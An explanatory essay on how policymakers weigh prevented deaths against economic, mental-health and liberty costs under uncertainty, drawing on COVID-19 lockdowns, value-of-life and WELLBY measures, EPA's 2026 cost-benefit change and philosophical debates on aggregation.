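# Weighing deaths against economic, mental-health and liberty costs when policy outcomes are uncertain

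## The choice and the units in which it is measured

Some public policies, such as speed limits and rules on factory emissions, prevent deaths by imposing smaller losses on many people. The largest recent examples are the orders governments issued during the COVID-19 pandemic to keep people at home, close schools and businesses, and stop travel. A pandemic restriction is any order that reduces contact between people to slow the spread of an infection.

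Proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence involve a similar choice. A pause would halt the training or research that makes the most capable AI systems more capable. A staged release would let that work continue but give access to a finished system in steps, perhaps to a few testers first and to the public much later, with each step depending on evidence from the last. Pacing, a looser term, means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it. The deaths that these measures might prevent are hypothetical but could be very numerous. In an interview with Gilson (2026), the economist Charles Jones describes two worst cases: someone uses AI to engineer a virus that kills everyone, or a superhuman system itself wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. The measures would also make people wait longer for any benefits from the systems.

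*When to release the lockdown* (Layard, Clark and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem governments faced in the first months of COVID-19. A minister choosing a date to end the restrictions had to balance deaths against incomes, unemployment, mental health and public confidence. Deaths are easy to see because they appear in registers within days or weeks. The losses that a protective policy itself causes, its secondary harms, are harder to see. Most are diffuse, meaning many people each lose a little. Some arrive late, as when a child who missed a year of school earns less at thirty. Many are hard to attribute to the policy, because a person who became depressed in April 2020 might have done so from fear of the virus.

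In the opinion article *Are We Better-Off?*, Pak, Adegboye and McBryde (2021) argued for phasing out Australia's lockdowns as vaccination rose. They listed lost schooling, postponed medical procedures, anxiety and domestic violence among the harms of lockdown, and complained that most studies counted only lost economic output. They also pointed out that the young, who were at little risk from the disease, bore much of the harm.

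### Which deaths, and compared with what

A death register records only the deaths that happened, so any figure for the deaths a policy prevented depends on a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the policy.

Excess deaths are a common starting point. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* defines them as the deaths reported in a period minus the deaths expected had there been no pandemic. The expected number comes from a statistical model fitted to deaths from 2015 to 2019 and projected forward. As WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains, this difference includes people killed by the virus and people who died because hospitals or livelihoods failed, minus those who would normally have died but survived because life had changed. Excess deaths therefore measure the combined effect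 of the pandemic and the response to it, compared with a world that had neither. Judging a restriction requires a different comparison, between the pandemic with that restriction and the pandemic without it.

In that second world, people would still respond to the disease. Pak and colleagues warn against "do-nothing" counterfactuals for this reason. People who hear that a disease is spreading stay away from restaurants without an order, so a model that ignores this overestimates how many lives the order saved. It also overestimates the order's costs, since some of those restaurants would have lost their customers anyway.

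The deaths a restriction prevents are statistical, meaning that nobody can say in advance whom it will save, and usually nobody can say afterwards. Norman Daniels, in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* (2012), contrasts a passenger injured in a car crash on a particular corner with the person who, according to traffic records, will be in a similar crash tomorrow. People give more readily to help the injured passenger. Hammitt and Treich, in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2007), treat the distinction as a matter of degree, in which lives become more "identified" as information accumulates about how much risk each person faces.

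Their simplest example shows why prices for statistical deaths hold only while each person's risk is small. Two people with equal wealth face a project that carries an average risk of death of one in four. If neither knows who is in danger, each would accept the risk for a third of their wealth. If both learn that one of them faces a risk of one in two and the other faces none, the endangered person asks for a sum equal to their whole wealth and the safe one asks for nothing, so the average rises to a half. A project that paid each of them 40% of their wealth would therefore pass only if neither knew who was in danger, although the expected number of deaths is the same either way. In the extreme case, which the philosopher John Broome raised in 1978, the victim is certain to die and no finite sum is enough.

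### Units for a life and for a loss

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $13 million. Economists infer these amounts from pay in dangerous jobs and from surveys, and critics dispute both methods. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with its yearly table of values, puts the VSL at $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025.

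The British equivalent is the "value of a prevented fatality". HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the manual UK officials use to appraise spending, states that this is the value of a small change in risk, not of a life, and that officials should not use it in emergencies or rescues. A pandemic is an emergency, but a policy during one can change most people's risk by very little, and the manual does not specify whether officials should use the figure in that case.

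The value of a statistical life (VSL) gives every death the same weight. Counting life years instead gives more weight to a death at thirty than to one at eighty. Pak and colleagues prefer this approach for COVID-19 because it mostly killed older people. The estimates they cite range from about five years of life lost per death, when most of the dead lived in nursing homes, to ten or twelve.

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, also adjusts for poor health. One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. According to a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, patients rate themselves on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and a formula that reflects the public's views converts their answers into a score. Full health scores 1, a state as bad as death scores 0, and worse states score below 0. In the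 briefing's example, a woman whose condition scores 0.61 has three years to live, which makes 1.83 QALYs. A treatment that raised her score to 0.97 and let her live five years would bring the total to 4.85, a gain of 3.02.

The monetary value of a QALY depends on who is paying. NICE, the body that advises on which medicines England's health service should fund, now uses £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, while the Treasury uses £70,000. POST notes that NICE's figure reflects what a fixed health budget could buy elsewhere, whereas the Treasury's reflects what society would pay for the gain.

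Someone who is healthy but spends three months shut indoors, idle and lonely, may lose little on the QALY scale. The WELLBY captures more of that loss. One WELLBY is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Life satisfaction is measured by the survey question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) counts a one-point change that lasts six months as half a WELLBY, and values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

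*WELLBY* (Frijters and Krekel, 2025) presents the WELLBY as a measure of both the quality and the length of life. Using it to measure length requires deciding where on the scale being alive is no better than being dead, because a year of life is worth only the points above that level. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), which is not government policy, assumes that the level is 1. One small British study put it at about 2, but the paper uses a lower figure because far more people answer 2 or lower than take their own lives. People without health problems report about 8, so a healthy year is worth 8 minus 1, or 7 WELLBYs. The paper acknowledges that the evidence for the bottom of the scale is thin.

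### Risk and deep uncertainty

A choice is made under risk when the probabilities of its outcomes are known or well supported. Analysts usually summarise such a choice by its expected value, which is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. HM Treasury allows officials to use an expected value as their central estimate, but concedes that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective" and warns that the usual ranges around an estimate often miss rare extremes such as a pandemic.

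Under deep uncertainty, no set of probabilities has good support. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term more broadly, as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. AI policy meets every part of that definition. Jones ran 10 million simulations of how much the United States should spend on reducing catastrophic AI risk, varying the size of the danger and the effectiveness of the spending. The optimal amount averaged a little over 8% of national income, but Gilson reports that it was zero in about a third of the runs. Such an average depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives each assumption.

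### An invented restriction

A hypothetical country has ten million people, who earn $60,000 a year on average. An epidemic is coming, and the government can impose a three-month restriction. There is a 20% chance that the disease is severe, in which case the restriction prevents 20,000 deaths, and an 80% chance that it is mild, in which case it prevents 1,250. The expected number of deaths prevented is 5,000 (4,000 from the severe case plus 1,000 from the mild one). Each death prevented adds ten years of life, assumed for simplicity to be in good health, so the restriction saves 50,000 expected life years.

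The order also costs 2% of a year's income, which is $1,200 per person and $12 billion in total. It lowers life satisfaction by 0.2 points for a quarter of a year, which is 0.05 WELLBYs per person and 500,000 in total. Both figures exclude losses that the epidemic and people's own caution would have caused without an order. The averages include 20,000 people who suffer lasting depression or lose their jobs.

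The table prices each death at $13 million, each QALY at $40,000 (not far from NICE's range) and each life year at 7 WELLBYs.

| Unit | Gain if mild | Gain if severe | Expected gain | Loss | Verdict on expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL | $16.25 billion | $260 billion | $65 billion | $12 billion | Passes |
| QALY | $0.5 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion | $12 billion | Fails |
| WELLBY | 87,500 | 1.4 million | 350,000 | 500,000 | Fails |

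The facts are identical in all three rows. Most of the gap between the first two comes from the price put on a year of life. Spreading $13 million over ten years gives $1.3 million a year, more than thirty times $40,000. The restriction breaks even at $240,000 per life year, so it would still fail if the QALY price were doubled. At the QALY price it fails even if the disease turns out to be severe, and at the VSL it passes even if the disease is mild, so better forecasts of the epidemic would not change the decision for someone committed to either price.

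Measured in WELLBYs, the restriction passes in the severe case and fails in the mild one, so the forecast does matter. The doubt about where death belongs on the scale matters less than one might expect, because the restriction would break even on the expected figures only if a life year contained 10 WELLBYs, the full length of the scale. The result is more vulnerable to error in the 0.2-point figure for the average loss of satisfaction. If the true loss were below 0.14 points, the restriction would pass, and a survey could easily miss that difference.

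The dollar rows leave out unhappiness, and the WELLBY row counts lost income only to the extent that it makes people less satisfied. Pak and colleagues object to comparing a VSL with lost output alone, because the VSL puts a price on everything people get from living, while output is only part of what they lose. The objection is sound, but it does not change the first verdict. The lost WELLBYs come to £6.5 billion at the Treasury's value of £13,000 each. Adding all of that to the $12 billion counts some losses twice, and the total is still far below $65 billion.

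The rows also do not show who loses. Beforehand, or ex ante, every resident faces roughly the same trade, giving up $1,200 and living through three duller months for a one-in-2,000 reduction in the risk of death. Afterwards, or ex post, most people are slightly poorer, thousands are alive who would otherwise have died, and 20,000 have damaged lives. The totals already include the losses of those 20,000, so pointing to them does not change any verdict in the table. Whether it should is a question about aggregation, which means combining different people's gains and losses into one total.

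People who accept every number in the example can still disagree about the restriction because they use different decision rules, which are procedures for choosing among options based on their possible outcomes and any probabilities. People who take the welfare view think the government should put all gains and losses on one scale and choose the option with the best expected total. Others put the gravest individual losses first, so that no number of dull evenings can outweigh a death, though a lasting depression perhaps can count against one. More cautious people distrust the 20% and 80% figures and want the government to guard against the worst outcome. Others think liberty limits what the government may do to improve the total, so confining ten million people may be wrong even when it produces the best total.

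## Counting every effect on one scale of welfare

A government that refuses to put deaths and incomes on one scale still makes choices that imply a monetary value for preventing a death. If it pays $2 million for a crash barrier that should prevent one death but turns down a $20 million barrier that would do the same, it has implicitly valued preventing a death at between $2 million and $20 million. OHE (2021), a British health economics research body, calls a monetary value for life and health inevitable because new roads, like new medicines, change how long people live.

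People who take the welfare view want the price put on preventing a death stated openly, since an unstated price tends to become zero or infinite. HM Treasury warns in the Green Book that leaving fatality risk out of an appraisal would in effect treat safety as worthless. An infinite price is also unworkable, because it would justify ending all road and air travel, which, as the R Street Institute notes, would probably kill people in other ways. A single stated price also saves lives. If one department prevents deaths at $2 million each and another at $20 million, moving $100 million from the second to the first prevents 45 more deaths.

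Money spent on one patient also can't be spent on others, whose losses are just as real even though nobody can identify them. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate, from 2008/09 data, that England's health service produced 773 QALYs for every extra £10 million it spent, or one per £12,936. The same £10 million spent on a new medicine at £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's current range, produces 286. Costs have risen since 2008, so the true gap is probably smaller.

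The decision rule that goes with this view is to maximise expected welfare. Let pₛ be the probability that the world turns out to be in state s (a severe epidemic, say), and let uᵢ(a, s) be the welfare of person i in that state if the government chooses option a. The government should choose the option with the highest value of

W(a) = Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ uᵢ(a, s).

The inner sum adds up welfare across people, and the outer sum averages over states. An analyst could instead work out each person's expected welfare first and then add up the people. The total would be the same because both steps are plain addition, so ex ante and ex post judgements never conflict under this rule. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces uᵢ with money. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, add that cost-benefit analysis has a political advantage, because it is already a standard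 tool of democratic government and can justify spending against catastrophes without asking voters to care about unborn generations.

### An agency that stopped pricing deaths

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated how many deaths each air-pollution rule would prevent and multiplied the number by a value of a statistical life (VSL). Ozone and PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 micrometres across, caused most of those deaths. The agency stopped doing this in January 2026, in the impact analysis for a rule on gas turbines. Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), a law firm's advisory, describes the change as "tucked into" a routine review that the law requires every eight years.

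EPA (2026) argued that its single dollar figures had given the public "a false sense of precision". Many of them used an average dollar benefit per ton of pollution, which ignores how many people live downwind. As the air gets cleaner, more of the estimated benefit comes from reductions below the national standards, where health effects are harder to measure. The agency will keep counting tons of emissions, and it promises to put dollar values on health effects again once it trusts its models. A spokesperson told Axios that declining to monetize an effect is different from declining to consider it (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

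Yet the same document gives dollar figures for everything else. At a 3% discount rate, it puts compliance costs at $19.4 million and savings for turbine operators at $53 million to $106 million, for a net saving of $34 million to $87 million. For nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone and fine particles, it gives only yearly tonnages. The total change from 2025 to 2032 ranges from a cut of 765 tons to an increase of 220 tons. The analysis therefore shows that the rule saves money but not whether it makes the air cleaner. Its fuel savings also cover each turbine's full 30-year life, while its emissions figures stop in 2032.

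The stakes of this one rule are small, but the practice matters more for large ones. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, gives the example of the recent national standard for fine particles. EPA had expected it to cost about $590 million in 2032, prevent at least 2,000 deaths that year and bring benefits of over $22 billion. At $13 million per death, preventing 45 deaths would cover the cost. The standard would still break even if the estimate of 2,000 were more than forty times too high, without counting any reduction in asthma attacks. HM Treasury calls such a break-even figure a switching value and tells officials to calculate one for their preferred option. Reporting a switching value is a better response to doubt than leaving the benefit blank, because readers will, as Robinson argues, take a blank to mean zero.

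Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply to EPA point by point. The agency had long published probability ranges and results from rival epidemiological studies, not just single figures. Expert panels had repeatedly endorsed its assumption that fine particles do harm even at low concentrations. Costs are uncertain too, because firms often find cheaper ways to comply than regulators foresee, and the turbine analysis covers that problem in one short paragraph. Hubbell led the team that built EPA's benefits software, so he is partly defending his own work, but the uneven treatment of costs and benefits he and Krupnick describe is plain in EPA's document. The complaint about per-ton averages is a fair reason to improve the modelling and widen the ranges, but it doesn't justify dropping one side of the comparison.

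Outside researchers have since put monetary values on some larger changes. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, estimated that completed and proposed rollbacks of US vehicle and power-plant standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. It valued the health benefits lost through the power-plant repeal at more than double EPA's estimate of the savings. The missing monetary values may not have caused these repeals, which fit a wider programme of deregulation, but they make it harder to use the government's own figures to argue against such a repeal.

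### Where the prices come from

According to the R Street Institute, analysts in the 1960s and 1970s valued a death at the person's lost future earnings, which meant that a pensioner's death counted as almost no loss. The modern value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on what people give up for safety.

The most common method uses wages. An economist collects data on workers' pay, education, experience and industry, along with the rate of fatal accidents in each job. A regression then estimates how much more people earn in riskier jobs when everything else measured is equal. Suppose the extra pay is $1,300 a year for an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000. Dividing the money by the risk gives the VSL:

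$1,300 ÷ (1/10,000) = $13 million.

If 10,000 workers would each pay $1,300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Researchers can also estimate this value with a survey that asks people directly whether they would pay $1,300 to remove that risk.

Wage studies assume that workers know the risks of their jobs and could find safer work, which is untrue of many workers. They also cover only people willing to take dangerous jobs, who may mind danger less than others. In surveys, respondents often offer to pay nearly as much for a tiny cut in risk as for one ten times larger, so the smaller cut yields a VSL almost ten times higher. HM Treasury tells officials to use such surveys only when they have no robust evidence from behaviour, although its own value for a QALY comes from surveys.

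The US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million took effect in March 2026. Britain still values a WELLBY at £13,000. When an MP asked in June 2026 about updating the guidance, the Chancellor pointed to the 2021 document and the new Green Book, according to Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026). The Treasury's £70,000 for a QALY is in 2020/21 prices. Healthcare Economist's *Does the UK use £15,000, £30,000 or a £70,000 per QALY cost-effectiveness* (2024) adjusted it for inflation to £82,510, or about $105,000. NICE's range was £5,000 lower at both ends until this year (NICE, 2026).

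The British figures put very different monetary values on a year in good health. The WELLBY row uses the Treasury's assumption that such a year contains 7 WELLBYs.

| Basis | Price of one healthy year |
|---|---|
| What the health service's extra spending produced, 2008/09 | £12,936 |
| NICE, standard threshold | £25,000 to £35,000 |
| HM Treasury, QALY (2020/21 prices) | £70,000 |
| HM Treasury, 7 WELLBYs (2019 prices) | £91,000 |
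| NICE, ultra-rare diseases | £100,000 to £300,000 |

The two Treasury rows differ even though officials tried to align them. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* tied only the bottom of the WELLBY range, £10,000, to the QALY value of £70,000, which is seven times as large. The central WELLBY figure, £13,000, is 30% higher than the bottom one. The gap between the Treasury and NICE is a bigger problem. A government that judged a lockdown at £70,000 per QALY while its health service refused cancer drugs at £40,000 would be paying far more to save a year of life from infection than from cancer. NICE's fixed budget explains the gap but does not show that patients should accept it.

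The same guidance can put a monetary value on secondary harms. In a worked example, HM Treasury values a year's work for a young person on the minimum wage who would otherwise be unemployed. The person gains £10,456 after lost benefits, which the Treasury multiplies by 2.4 because people in the poorest fifth benefit more from each extra pound. Unemployment also lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points beyond the effect of lost income, which adds £5,980 and brings the total to £31,074 a year. One healthy year of life is therefore equivalent to a little over two such years of unemployment if a QALY is valued at £70,000, and to about one if it is valued at £30,000.

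### Disputes over the prices

Several of the objections to VSL follow from its definition. Let u(w) be the welfare of being alive with wealth w, v(w) the value a person places on leaving that wealth to heirs, and p the risk of death they already face. Economists write u′ and v′ for the value of one more dollar in each case. Then

VSL = [u(w) − v(w)] ÷ [(1 − p) u′(w) + p v′(w)].

The numerator is how much better it is to live than to die, and the denominator is the expected value of an extra dollar.

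Richer people would lose more consumption by dying and miss each dollar less, so their VSL is higher. If agencies used these separate values, cleaning the air over a rich suburb would be worth more than cleaning it over a poor one. They avoid that result by applying one national average to everyone, though they let the average rise as the country gets richer. Growth in real incomes, together with inflation, raised the US figure from $9.1 million in 2012 to its present level. But if poor households pay for a safety rule through higher prices, they may pay $1,300 for a reduction in risk that they would have valued at $500. Whether the average helps or harms them therefore depends on who pays for the protection.

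The effect of age on the value of a statistical life (VSL) is less clear. An 80-year-old has fewer years to lose than a 40-year-old, which lowers the VSL, but may also have savings and little time to spend them, which raises it by making each extra dollar worth less to them. Aldy and Viscusi (2008), in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, found that among American workers the VSL rose from $3.7 million at ages 18 to 24 to $9.7 million at 35 to 44, then fell to $3.4 million at 55 to 62. Because their data cover only people of working age, the VSL remains uncertain for the older people who made up most COVID-19 deaths. In the early 2000s, EPA tried using a 37% lower value for people over 70, but dropped it in 2003 after protests against what critics called a "senior death discount".

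A flat VSL values every life equally, but it places a much higher value on each remaining year of an old person's life than on each of a young person's. If $13 million is right for someone with 40 years left, each year is worth $325,000. At that rate, preventing the death of someone with ten years left is worth $3.25 million. The hypothetical restriction in the previous section would still be worth its costs at $325,000 per life year, since it broke even at $240,000.

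Counting life-years also raises a fairness objection, and adjusting the years for health strengthens it. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025) notes that QALYs can undervalue treatments for disabled and older people who may never return to full health. If a disability puts someone at 0.6 on the scale, ten more years of life count as 6 QALYs for them, compared with 10 for someone in full health. Defenders answer that a measure that ignored health could give no credit for curing pain. They are right, and this supports using quality weights to compare treatments for living patients, but it is a much weaker reason to use them when deciding whose death to prevent.

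Hammitt and Treich's two-person example showed that prices based on small risks fail when the risk is large. Gilson reports that Jones multiplies a VSL of $10 million by a 1% risk of death to get $100,000, which is more than annual US output per person, about $86,000. This calculation assumes that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk, but it can't do so indefinitely because nobody can pay more than they have. For example, a hypothetical woman with $2 million in lifetime wealth, whose welfare is 3.75 − 1/w when alive (with w in millions of dollars) and zero when dead, has a VSL of $13 million.

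| Risk of death | Risk × VSL | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,300 | $1,299 | $1,301 |
| 1 in 100 | $130,000 | $122,000 | $141,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.3 million | $788,000 | $5.2 million |

At 1 in 10,000, the three columns agree to within a dollar or so. At 1 in 10, the straight-line figure is far above what she would pay and far below what she would accept, and once the risk passes about 13%, no sum would persuade her to bear it. For risks this large, the right figure depends on whether she has a right to be safe, so that others must compensate her, or whether she must buy her own safety. Most policies avoid this problem because they change each person's risk only slightly, even when the background risk is 1%. The problem does arise for a nursing home in a severe epidemic, and for any single measure that would remove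 most of a large danger.

WELLBYs avoid dollars but rely on a 0-to-10 scale, and one person's 7 may be another's 5. If each person uses the scale consistently, such differences largely cancel out when researchers track changes in large groups. It is harder to know whether the step from 3 to 4 represents as much welfare as the step from 7 to 8. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) showed that stretching the scale in ways the data cannot rule out can reverse which of two groups is happier on average. By contrast, *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) followed tens of thousands of people in three countries and found that lower scores predicted leaving a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, in a relationship close to a straight line. This makes extreme stretching hard to believe, though it does not prove that the steps are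 equal.

Small effects deserve more suspicion. HM Treasury's wellbeing guidance warns that earlier questions in a survey can influence later answers. It also warns that people answer differently by telephone than face to face, so officials should not compare the two. Many surveys switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews during the pandemic, when researchers wanted to detect changes of a few tenths of a point.

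Comparing life satisfaction with death also requires choosing a zero point, the score at which a year of life counts as equal to being dead. Moving it from 1 to 2 lowers the value of a year at 8 from 7 WELLBYs to 6, but it halves the value of a year for someone with severe depression who reports 3, from 2 WELLBYs to 1. Uncertainty about the zero point therefore matters little for the average citizen and a great deal for the unhappiest people, whose years already count for less in a WELLBY total.

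### Extra weight for the worse off

Plain cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. HM Treasury corrects for this by multiplying a group's gains and losses by (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3, so a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for a group on half the median income. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra income falls as a person's income rises. Once gains and losses are converted into units of welfare, each unit counts equally, whoever has it.

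Matthew Adler, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *Measuring Social Welfare* (2019) for going further. His preferred social welfare function is prioritarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to the gains and losses of people who are worse off. It replaces the plain sum with

W = Σᵢ g(uᵢ), where g(u) = u^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ).

Here uᵢ is person i's lifetime well-being, and γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off get. When γ is 0, the formula is the plain sum, and when γ is 1, the logarithm of u replaces g. A small gain in well-being has a weight of u^(−γ), so the same gain counts twice as much for someone with half the lifetime well-being if γ is 1, and four times as much if γ is 2.

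In this example, an 80-year-old woman has had a good life, worth 7 WELLBYs a year, or 560 in all. A restriction would give her five more years, worth 35 WELLBYs. It would also put some low-paid young workers out of work for a year, and each would lose $30,000 and, counting the lasting effects, 1 WELLBY. Without the restriction, each worker could expect a lifetime total of 400 WELLBYs. The table shows how many workers' losses would exactly balance her gain.

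| Method | Workers needed to balance her five years |
|---|---|
| Money, with a flat VSL of $13 million | 433 |
| Money, with $325,000 per life year | 54 |
| Plain sum of well-being (γ = 0) | 35 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 24 |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | 17 |

Giving priority to the worse off roughly doubles the workers' weight at most. Dropping the flat VSL matters far more, so someone who thinks lockdown analyses neglected the young should probably start with the flat VSL. The priority also goes to people with worse lives, not to the young as such. If the workers could expect lifetime totals of 600, it would take 36 of them with a γ of 1, slightly more than under the plain sum.

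Youth matters much more when the young person's life is at stake. Saving a 25-year-old who would live to 80 at the same 7 WELLBYs a year adds 11 times as much well-being as the woman's five years. With γ at 1, it counts 19 times as much, because a person who dies at 25 has had so little well-being. Adler, Ferranna, Hammitt and Treich (2021) call this a basis for "fair innings", the idea that everyone has a claim to a reasonable span of life. In *Fair Innings?*, they ran simulations on US incomes and survival rates and found that a moderate γ gave priority to the young while making income almost irrelevant to the value of saving a life. They think this is close to most people's view. It is very different from VSL, which rises with income.

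When outcomes are uncertain, an analyst can apply g to each person's expected well-being (the ex ante version) or apply it to how each life turns out and then take the expectation (ex post). The two versions can disagree, a problem the plain sum does not have. Imagine that everyone has a life worth 400, and that a policy would give each person an even chance of 600 or 220. Each person's expected well-being rises to 410, so the policy is an improvement under the ex ante version. But with γ at 1, the gamble is only as good as a certain 363 under the ex post version, which makes the policy worse than the status quo. Adler defended the ex post version in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), arguing that what matters morally is how people's lives actually go. Critics find it strange to reject a policy for the sake of people who all have reason to want it.

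Analysts cannot find the right γ from a wage study or survey, because it expresses a moral judgement about priority, but they can report the result for several values. The formula also needs a meaningful zero for a whole life, which makes the doubts about the bottom of the life-satisfaction scale more serious than they are for a plain sum of changes. Because the formula is still a sum, enough workers who each lose a year's pay will outweigh the woman's five years at any of these values of γ, and so will a much larger number of people who each lose one pleasant afternoon.

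## Putting the gravest individual losses first

Some philosophers reject any sum, plain or prioritarian, in which enough minor losses can outweigh a death. They believe a government should prevent one death rather than any number of mild headaches. Most of them also believe numbers matter when the competing loss is grave, so preventing enough cases of paralysis can take priority over preventing a death. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs limited aggregation.

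### Comparing people one at a time

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, rejected adding losses across people altogether. He pointed out that many people's minor headaches do not give anyone a migraine, and he reasoned about deaths in the same way. When a rescuer can save either one stranger or many, each stranger stands to lose their own life, and nobody stands to lose more. On this view, as Sanders explains, a rescuer choosing between one person and ten billion should toss a coin unless there is a special reason to favour either side, which gives everyone an equal chance of living.

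*Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit, 1978) restates a case that Taurek used to support his view. Someone can save either the life of one stranger, X, or the arm of another, Y. If Y were choosing, morality would permit him to save his own arm. Taurek assumed that everyone else ought to do whatever Y ought to do, and concluded that nobody has a duty to save X's life rather than Y's arm. Parfit replies that Y differs from the rest of us because the arm is his. Morality may let people save their own limbs rather than a stranger's life, but still require a health minister, whose own limbs are not at risk, to take account of the difference between a life and an arm.

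Few people accept tossing a coin to decide which group to save. A minister who did would have no reason to prefer a policy that saves 20,000 people to one that saves 20 others.

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) also compares people one at a time, but reaches a less extreme conclusion. Scanlon is a contractualist, who thinks an act is right only if it is allowed by some principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects someone in their own position, so they cannot add their complaints together. In his best-known example, electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room and is giving him painful shocks. His colleagues can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. Because no single viewer's complaint about missing part of the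 match is as serious as Jones's complaint about his agony, Scanlon concludes that the colleagues should free him at once, however many people are watching.

Scanlon thought that numbers could count in some conflicts between unequal harms. If the lesser harm is still serious enough to be "relevant" to the worse one, a rescuer may consider how many people would suffer each. If it is not relevant, the rescuer should prevent the worse harm, however many people would suffer the lesser one. Tomlin (2017) notes in *On Limited Aggregation* that Scanlon has trouble fitting this view into his own theory, which is meant to consider each person's complaint separately.

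### Voorhoeve's test

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) turned the idea of relevance into a five-step procedure he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete when it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off that person would be without it.
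4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. The right choice is the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

Suppose a young adult's claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid paraplegia 40, and a claim to avoid a day's headache 0.001. If we simply added up the claims, we would let the young adult die to prevent 100,001 headaches. Under Voorhoeve's procedure, three cases of paraplegia outweigh the death because their combined strength is 120, but the headaches are never counted.

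The result depends on where step 4 draws the line. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) proposes that a weaker claim is relevant if the person who holds it could put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim, while having as much concern for themselves as morality permits and as little for strangers as it allows. A man about to become paraplegic may spend his only resources on saving himself even if a stranger dies as a result, but a man about to get a headache may not. Taurek had used nearly the same permission, for a man to save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, to argue that nobody else has a duty to prefer the life. Voorhoeve uses it only to decide which claims go into the total.

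Many people share the judgements the test is meant to explain. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and subscribers to a European philosophy mailing list. About 64% said that some number of paraplegias could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could, 31% said neither could, and 4% said both could. Voorhoeve concedes that the sample is unrepresentative and that the survey probably attracted people already interested in the question.

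Voorhoeve also cites Oregon's 1990 priority list for Medicaid, the US health programme for the poor. Officials recommended ranking tooth capping above treatment for fatal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged. People who think a death outweighs every lesser loss would have been just as angry, so the episode is better evidence against simply adding up gains and losses than for his particular threshold.

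The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that every public health system spends money on minor ailments while some patients die for lack of treatment, and hardly anyone protests. Voorhoeve replies that treating minor ailments can prevent grave losses. A cold occasionally becomes a life-threatening lung infection, and in a large population a few such cases are almost certain. He adds that taxpayers may contribute more to a system that treats their own minor ailments, in which case the money does not come from dying patients. His point about colds also applies to restrictions, because three months of loneliness is a small loss for most people but will cause severe depression in some when millions are affected.

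### Speed limits and chains of harms

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that most people already let small benefits outweigh deaths. A national US speed limit of 50 miles per hour would very probably save many lives a year. Most people think the government has no duty to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Norcross challenges anyone who accepts those deaths to explain why it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to cure a vast number of headaches.

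Norcross considers eight possible explanations and rejects them all. One is that nobody can identify the victims of higher speed limits. He imagines a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. Dropping a bomb on the city would be just as wrong whether or not the governor had first recorded their names. Another explanation is that governments merely allow road deaths, whereas curing the headaches requires killing someone. In reply, Norcross describes a man carrying a cure for a town's headaches, who will miss his train if he stops to save a drowning baby. Leaving the baby to drown would not be killing it, yet it seems just as wrong.

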